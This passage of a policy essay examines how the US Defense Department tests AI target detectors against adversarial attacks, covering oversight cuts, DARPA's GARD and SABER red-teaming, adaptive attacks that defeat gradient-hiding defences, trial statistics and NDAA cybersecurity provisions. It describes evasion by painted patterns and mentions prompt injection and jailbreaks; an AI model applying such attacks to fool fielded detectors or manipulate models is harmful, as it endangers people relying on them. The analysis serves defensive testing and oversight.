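The armed services run most operational tests themselves. A Pentagon office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the most important programmes, and reviews and approves their exceptions to the AI test manual. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law.

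Former officials disagreed about the likely damage. Some quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse without affecting safety. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, others said weapons might reach the troops sooner but DoD risked losing critical independent oversight.

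A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the cuts had reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee operational and live fire testing and had removed many of the staff who assess individual weapons. For several reasons, the office also shortened its list of programmes to oversee in 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) suggests that Congress consider whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee classified programmes and those in the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding. A new AI-equipped drone could easily be in either group.

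The review was about staffing and oversight, so it doesn't show that anybody cancelled an evasion test. But the AI test manual leaves the choice of attacks to each programme's testers, and the 2025 cuts made it less likely that anyone would notice if they chose an easy attack and reported that the detector passed.

### Tools and red teams

DoD has paid for tools that attack learned models. DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) worked on defences and ways to evaluate them. It released Armory, a testbed that runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence under repeatable conditions, so that teams can compare results. Armory works with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library begun at IBM that collects published attacks and defences.

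GARD also released APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken from different distances and angles and in varied light. The patches are designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. Some worked, occasionally even on a detector they weren't designed for. The photographs were taken on the ground, so they provide little evidence of what a drone would see from above.

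The Chief Digital and AI Office offers testers a related set of tools through a programme called JATIC. One of its libraries, HEART, adapts the IBM toolbox for test and evaluation. A tester who has the detector's parameters can use HEART to run known evasion attacks on stored images without programming them. This is an easy first check, but it can't show whether a pattern still fools the detector after being printed and exposed to weather, and it doesn't replace an attack designed for the particular detector.

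DARPA's *SABER* programme is meant to carry out such attacks in the field. It will build a model "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones that DoD could deploy within one to three years. Its people will attack systems that use AI, unlike Carroll's automated red teams, which would use AI to attack all kinds of systems.

The programme should last about two years. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, it has four stages:

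1. Four months to settle the plan and the experiments.
2. Nine months with four exercises on ground vehicles, which set baseline scores for attackers and defenders and let the red team improve between rounds.
3. The same again with drones.
4. A final stage to write up the tactics and procedures that worked.

The programme's partners include DOT&E, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data flow and the links between components. A red team testing the reconnaissance drone might combine a painted roof with interference on the radio link, so that the operator loses the raw video just when the detector misses the truck. Each attack could look tolerable if tested separately.

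These accounts describe plans, and neither gives a success rate for any attack.

### What would a sound test look like?

A test report should first state what the attacker knew, what they could change and what they could try out in advance. Cyber testers can already use a "white card" to skip a step, such as breaking in, and assume that it succeeded. Testers could use one to assume that the drone's model file had been stolen, and compute their pattern with the model's exact parameters. They could then repeat the test with a pattern computed on a substitute model. If the first pattern hid the truck on 60% of passes and the second on 10%, the programme would have a rough measure of how much it gains by keeping the file secret.

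Testers must also let the attacker adapt to the defence. Suppose the developer protects the detector by rounding every pixel to one of eight shades of grey. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value, and hence the score, exactly the same, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. The standard attack fails and the defence looks excellent. But the attacker can ignore the rounding while computing the gradient, then apply the resulting change to the real system. This can succeed because the rounding hid the weakness from the standard attack without removing it.

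This has happened repeatedly in published research. In a 2018 paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hiding the gradient. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

More recent defences have done no better. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025), tested twelve defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. The original papers on most of these defences reported that attacks almost never worked, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Testing a drone's detector against a fixed set of attacks can likewise greatly overstate its defences, though the percentages don't carry over because the detector is a different kind of model and takes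 a different kind of input.

A military test also needs real paint and a real camera at realistic heights, because printed attack patterns often work much less well than digital ones. A detector may fail a digital test even though no enemy could fool it in practice, or pass because nobody thought to simulate a crude trick that would work.

Finally, testers should measure the effect on the mission. Say a pattern makes the detector miss the truck in 90% of video frames, and the truck stays in view for 30 frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing it in every frame would be:

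0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%

Neighbouring frames look alike, so a pattern that hides the truck in one frame will probably hide it in the next. If a pattern with a 90% success rate per frame either works for the whole pass or not at all, the drone misses the truck on 90% of passes. If its success in each frame were independent of the others, the pattern would be nearly useless, because a single detection box is enough to alert the operator. The per-frame figure is the same in both cases, so testers have to fly the whole pass and count how often the operator learns of the truck.

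### How much do 60 clean trials prove?

Suppose the testers do all of this. They paint six patterns on trucks and fly ten passes over each, and the operator is alerted all 60 times. From these trials with paint, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the drone fails less than 5% of the time, the same claim they could make after the earlier 60 trials against nets, smoke and decoys.

That limit applies to the six patterns used equally often, though, and an enemy would use only the best one. For any single pattern the testers have just ten passes, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is:

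1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

So one of the patterns could hide the truck about a quarter of the time without the test revealing it. To bring the limit for each pattern below 5%, the testers would need 59 clean passes per pattern, or 354 in total. The passes would also have to be independent, and ten flights over the same truck on one sunny afternoon would not meet that condition.

Even 354 clean passes don't limit how often a seventh pattern that the enemy computes later could succeed. These statistics describe attacks drawn from the same source as the sample, and an adaptive adversary deliberately looks outside it, so more trials can't solve the problem. Testers can instead give a capable red team the detector's parameters and a fixed amount of time, then report the best attack it finds. The result would still be an upper limit on the detector's robustness, as Salvatore and colleagues explained,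 but an official would know how hard the red team had tried to defeat the detector.

### From test results to a decision

Someone then has to combine these results with the security assessment. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Chief Digital and AI Office, propose a way to do this in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. In their scheme, developers write down claims about a system, gather evidence for each one, and ask the people affected to accept or reject the argument. The top claim is always that the system, used within its defined scope, will do its job without unacceptable risk throughout its life.

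For the drone, a supporting claim might be that the operator learns of at least 80% of trucks painted by an attacker who has the model file, with the outdoor trials as evidence. A reviewer could accept the claim, reject it or ask for a test against a stronger attacker. Once the drone was fielded, the developer would have to reassess it regularly and after major changes, such as retraining.

Kapusta and colleagues argue that DoD needs such a scheme because it runs its reviews separately. In their illustrative scenario, penetration testers look for familiar software flaws and never try altered inputs, while a safety board approves a robot's mechanical parts without realising that a patch could make it move dangerously. Each review gives a good result, and nobody finds the weakness. This argument is very close to the conflation thesis, and it comes mostly from people inside the department. However,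 Kapusta and colleagues don't say that the scenario happened to a real programme.

The scheme sets no required level of performance, prescribes no test methods and assigns no roles. As under the NATO principles, a developer could define the drone's scope so narrowly that it excludes painted trucks. But the developer must write the scope down, so reviewers could see the gap and object.

In section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress calls for a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. The framework would close the gap between the two test manuals if it required an adaptive attack on every detector before authorization to operate, but it could leave testing unchanged if each programme may choose its own attacks.

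### Untested, or just unreported?

The lack of a rule doesn't prove that military models go untested, though critics of military AI sometimes infer this. Three separate findings are involved, and each needs its own evidence.

- No requirement to test: This is false for live fire testing, which must include evasion and poisoning. It is largely true of what has to happen before an ATO, at least in the public manuals.
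- No public evidence of testing: The two manuals, Kapusta and colleagues' paper and the descriptions of SABER give no results for a named weapon. DOT&E's annual reports to Congress are a more likely place to find one. DoD also has a good reason to keep such results secret, since a report that a certain pattern defeats a certain drone would tell the enemy what to paint.
- Evidence that no testing occurred: This would take something like a complete test report that lists every attack and includes no evasion, or an official who says that nobody tried it.

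DARPA comes closest to supplying the third kind. It calls DoD's ability to assess deployed AI systems for these weaknesses in operational settings "limited" and the resulting risks "largely unknown". Bastian went further and said that no well-developed capability for such assessments exists. DARPA wanted to fill this gap, so it had some reason to make it sound large, but it is also well placed to know. Its account suggests that realistic attacks on fielded models were rare, if they happened at all, when SABER began. It doesn't rule out laboratory tests or a classified trial of a particular drone.

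## Should military cybersecurity institutions be responsible for adversarial machine learning?

DoD spreads the testing of learned models across several offices, and its two test manuals don't require any of them to test the drone's detector against a paint attack before the drone gets its authority to operate (ATO). One remedy is to give responsibility for evasion and poisoning to the military's cybersecurity institutions. In DoD these include the chief information officer, the authorizing officials, the cyber red teams, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA).

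People can support making military cybersecurity institutions responsible for adversarial machine learning and still accept that fooling a detector differs from hacking a drone. Their argument is about which institutions have the staff, money and powers to get models tested soonest.

### The case for using what already exists

Nobody may use the drone without an authorization to operate (ATO), so an authorizing official can, without any new law, refuse to sign one until someone has tested the detector by attacking it. An engineer in a research office who finds a weakness in the detector can only report it.

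Cybersecurity bodies also employ cyber red teams, which attack DoD's systems to test them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1507 of the act prevents the defence secretary from eliminating certain red teams that support operational testing without first giving Congress a certification. By contrast, Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's testing-oversight office.

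The same act directs NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. NSA already gives such advice through its AI Security Center, including the 2025 guidance on poisoned data. This advice applies directly to stolen model files and corrupted datasets, but much less to a roof painted to fool a model.

Real attackers may also combine the two methods. Take the earlier example in which a pattern computed with the stolen model hid the truck on 60% of passes, and one computed on a substitute hid it on 10%. If the enemy has an even chance of stealing the file, the expected success rate is:

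0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

If the people who guard the network cut the chance of theft to 10%, the rate falls to 15%. That more than halves the danger from paint without changing the detector. But even perfect security would leave the rate at 10%, or higher if the enemy has an easy method, such as mud, that works without the file.

Building a new certification regime would be slow. DoD's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses contractors that handle certain kinds of regulated data, began with a provision in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2020. DoD finalised it only in autumn 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). A separate certificate for model robustness could easily take as long, and DoD would first need an agreed way to measure robustness.

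There is also a political argument. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes a Pentagon "Barrier Removal Board" meant to target anything that slows down AI. It warns that DoD may implement Congress's framework for assessing AI models with less attention to safety than the law suggests, but it sees cybersecurity as a safety-related area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree. A test may therefore survive only if officials call it "security" rather than "safety".

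This is a strong argument for giving cybersecurity officials some responsibility, but a weaker argument for giving them all of it, because an official can demand a test without knowing how to run one.

### What Congress has asked for

Congress has largely chosen to build on cybersecurity. The main provision is the US Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act that became law on 18 December 2025. It gives the defence secretary 180 days to develop and implement a policy for the whole department on the cybersecurity of AI and machine learning, including the models themselves. The policy must address threats specific to AI, and Congress gives these examples:

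- model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a saved model so that it runs when somebody loads the file
- model tampering
- data leakage
- adversarial prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a language model processes
- model extraction
- model jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions
- supply chain attacks

Evasion isn't on the list. Neither is data poisoning, although a poisoned dataset from a supplier would count as a supply chain attack.

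Prompt injection and jailbreaks, however, work through the inputs of an unaltered model, as a painted roof does. Congress has therefore already accepted that cybersecurity can include such attacks, and it would be hard to argue that fooling an image detector belongs elsewhere on principle. Most of the examples fit chatbots and downloaded model files better than a detector on a drone, so the drafters may have had other systems in mind.

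The list is also open-ended, so a policy that covered evasion would comply with section 1512, and one that ignored evasion probably would too. Congress does require standards for testing, but describes their purpose as protecting systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". That wording does not clearly cover evasion, because the truck's owner can paint the truck without corrupting anything on the drone or needing anyone's authorisation.

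*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), also by Congress, deals mainly with contractors. It orders a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that DoD acquires. It names data poisoning, as a supply chain risk, alongside theft and "adversarial tampering", which Congress doesn't define. Crowell & Moring take tampering to mean that attackers deliberately compromise hardware, software, data or processes, which hardly covers painting a truck to fool a model. "Physical security" hardly covers it either, since the term normally means guards, fences and locks.

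The table applies the two sections to attacks on the drone and, for comparison, to one on a chatbot.

| Attack | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the model file | Implied: data leakage, model extraction | Named: theft |
| Swapping the model file | Named: model tampering | Implied: adversarial tampering |
| Poisoned pictures from a supplier | Implied: supply chain attacks | Named: data poisoning |
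| A scene staged for the drone's camera | Not named | Unclear; poisoning appears only as a supply chain risk |
| A painted roof | Not named | Not named |
| Text that manipulates a chatbot | Named: prompt injection, jailbreaks | Not named |

A third provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025), requires the chief information officer, by 18 December 2026, to add material on the "unique cybersecurity challenges" of AI to the cyber training that all service members and civilian employees must take. Such a general course won't teach assessors to compute an adversarial patch, though it may teach operators to distrust an empty screen. Section 1512 separately calls for training personnel to identify and mitigate weaknesses specific to AI, which could produce assessors who can do this if DoD pays for it.

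Congress gave the cyber offices only part of the responsibility. Section 1533 put the assessment of AI models under a team led by the Chief Digital and AI Office.

### What extending contractor certification would do

Section 1513 requires DoD to draw on existing cybersecurity documents as far as feasible, including NIST's Special Publication 800 series, and to implement the framework as an extension of its existing schemes, including CMMC. DoD must then change its contract rules so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department follow the framework.

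NIST's 800 series contains its catalogue of security controls, but its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning models, which describes evasion at length, is in a different series. DoD can use the taxonomy, because Congress's word "including" doesn't limit it to the 800 series, but officials who rely on the documents they already know could miss it.

An assessor could check who can log in to the training servers of the company that built the drone's detector, how the company stores the model's parameters and where its training pictures came from. Those checks would make theft and poisoning harder, but the assessor could complete them all without testing the detector on any pictures of trucks.

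Congress also tells DoD to scale the requirements to the risk from the technology "being stolen or tampered with". If the company adapted a free public model using ordinary photographs, an enemy would gain little by stealing the result, so the company might face light requirements. But the enemy could download the same public model and use it to compute a pattern. The requirements could therefore be lightest for the detectors that are easiest to imitate.

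The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems that cyber attackers are likely to want. That is reasonable if the main fear is that a foreign state will copy an advanced language model. But this priority doesn't cover a small detector on a cheap drone, even if soldiers' lives depend on the detector.

DoD must also weigh the security benefits against slower AI development. A field trial with painted trucks is expensive and visibly delays a programme, while the failure it is meant to prevent may never happen, so DoD could easily decide against the trial.

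### Has the policy appeared?

The policy under section 1512 was due on 16 June 2026, and DoD doesn't appear to have published one. It may have issued a restricted version or missed the deadline. The secretary also had to give the two armed services committees a report by 31 August on DoD's AI security practices, including gaps in its protection against threats specific to AI. Congress didn't require DoD to publish that report.

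Section 1513 sets no deadline for its framework. Congress asked only for a plan with milestones and a progress update, also due on 16 June. CMMC's history suggests that contractors could wait years for binding rules, which weakens one of the main arguments for building on what exists.

DoD could easily cover evasion by having the new policy require an evasion test for models whose errors would endanger people. The policy could leave the details to DoD's advisory July 2025 guide, which already lists evasion as a threat.

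### A reporting programme that isn't yet law

A proposal in the House of Representatives is broader. Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a central programme to collect, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across DoD. It defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" in an AI system or related component that could, among other things, materially affect mission performance. A detector that misses painted trucks fits that definition even if nobody has broken into the system.

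The definition of an incident is just as useful. It includes any event in which an AI system materially degrades mission performance in real use or in a realistic test, as well as near misses in which the system could foreseeably have caused significant harm. If an operator happens to notice a truck in the raw video that the detector missed, the unit would have to report the miss promptly.

An official would then sort each report by whether it needs a response from the whole department, the programme or the local unit. For reports that need a department-wide response, DoD would need a corrective action plan and would have to confirm that any mitigation in it was in place before using the system further. The possible responses include repairs, retesting and restrictions on deployment, so the process also suits weaknesses that cannot be patched.

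The proposal is limited because it depends on someone noticing the attack. If the detector misses the truck and nobody watches the video, there is no report. The programme could spread knowledge of an attack quickly once one unit had found it, but it would do little to help units find it.

Although the proposal is under the heading "Cybersecurity", the secretary could appoint any "appropriate official" to run it. The Senate Armed Services Committee would instead put a central repository of incident reports in a law on how DoD reviews autonomous weapons and AI capabilities. The two chambers seem to agree that DoD should collect such reports, but not on where the system belongs.

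The House passed its bill, including the reporting programme, on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed eight days earlier. On 17 November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still listed the bill among Congress's unfinished business and called its future uncertain, because Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. Negotiators could drop the programme, or Congress could revive it in a later year.

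### The case against

The most common worry is about skills, because the job would go to assessors with no experience of AI, like the one Carroll imagines. Training can help, and Congress has ordered some, but a penetration tester would also have to learn how ink reflects sunlight and how much detail a camera can resolve from 60 m.

This objection is easy to overstate, since other institutions are short of these skills too. Cyber red teams are at least used to thinking like an enemy, and they could hire machine learning specialists more easily than a new office could build a red team from nothing.

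A more serious difficulty is that cybersecurity managers can measure progress by counting the flaws that engineers have fixed. By that measure, a weakness to evasion that retraining can't remove only makes the programme look bad, so managers would have a reason not to look for it. They would need a different measure for models, such as the success rate of the best attack found so far, and would have to accept that this rate may rise when someone finds a better attack.

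The third problem is that a certificate could give commanders false confidence in a detector. Suppose that 20 of 100 contractors' detectors would withstand a good attack with printed patterns, and that certification checks only networks and files. If contractors with careful network security are no more likely to have robust models, about 20% of the certified contractors' detectors would withstand the attack too. A commander who reads "certified for AI security" might reasonably assume a much higher figure, and so not ask for a test they might otherwise have requested.

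The certificate could avoid this harm by listing the attacks the assessor considered and including the words "robustness not assessed" where nobody tried any. Contractors may not accept that wording on a document they use to win business.

Congress is also planning to reorganise the cyber institutions. The House committee's bill orders a review of at least five senior cyber offices and organisations to reduce overlap, and calls for one official to be responsible for the security of DoD's information networks. The Senate version creates a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks. Either change might eventually give someone the authority to take on model security. For now, the argument for using an existing institution is less convincing because Congress thinks that institution is too fragmented to do its present job.

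The Senate bill would also standardise the RMF across the services. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the aim as reducing the administrative burden. If the standard package had a line for the results of an adaptive attack on the model, every authorizing official would see whether any had been reported. Without that line, an official who wanted the results would have to request them separately from the standard package.

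### Other places to put the job

Test offices are the strongest alternative. They already name evasion and poisoning in their AI manual, and they know how to run trials with real vehicles in bad weather. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) shows how this might work. The organisation studies models that pursue goals their users didn't intend. It welcomes the cybersecurity provisions but would run its own evaluations through DoD's existing developmental and operational tests. Testers would compare the results with failure rates set in advance in the test plan.

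For the drone, the plan might require the operator to learn of at least 80% of painted trucks. Setting the figure beforehand matters because programme staff who see a result of 55% first may decide that it is enough. This option would take time and staff, because DoD would have to either move the evasion test earlier or delay the ATO, and also rebuild some of the oversight it has cut.

Electronic-warfare units are used to retesting equipment as the enemy adapts, but they would need new staff and couldn't do much about stolen files or dishonest labellers.

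Programme offices know the system best, control its budget and can use the contract to require access to the model's parameters. They could also start immediately. But they would be less independent, because the manager who orders the test also has to meet the delivery date and could choose an easy attack.

A newer candidate is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Its mission, set out in an internal memo of 30 November, includes to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

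Vincent's report mentions no duty to test models or protect them against attack. The command's mission includes adaptation, which might one day cover retraining detectors when the enemy repaints its vehicles, but that is a generous reading. A command that exists to field cheap drones quickly would also have much the same conflict of interest as a programme office, on a larger scale. It might still be a good place to collect reports of trucks that the detectors missed, because its own units would fly many of the drones.

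The command's duties aren't final. It needs authority from Congress, and its planners were due to discuss their proposed buying powers with lawmakers by 31 December. Congress could make an independent evasion test a condition of those powers.

### Splitting the work

A joint arrangement would let each institution do the part it is good at. The authorizing official would refuse an ATO until the package included an adaptive attack on the model. Cyber testers would test whether an intruder could steal the model file, and machine learning specialists would compute adversarial patterns with and without access to that file. A test range would then fly the drone over trucks painted with the patterns. The programme office would pay and supply the parameters, but wouldn't choose the attacks.

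This seems better than giving the whole job to any one of them. Cybersecurity officials would keep their most valuable power, which is to say no, but would not be treated as experts on image detectors. It is also compatible with the legislation Congress has passed, because sections 1512 and 1513 don't prevent DoD from using testers outside the cyber offices.

Involving four groups requires coordination, and all of them could again overlook evasion unless one named person is responsible for the result. The authorizing official, who already accepts the remaining risk, is the natural choice.

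Programmes would also wait longer for approval, and many already find the process too slow. DoD could limit the delay by matching the test to the consequences of failure. A model that sorts maintenance photographs might need only a quick digital check with existing tools, while a detector that helps choose targets would need the full outdoor trial.
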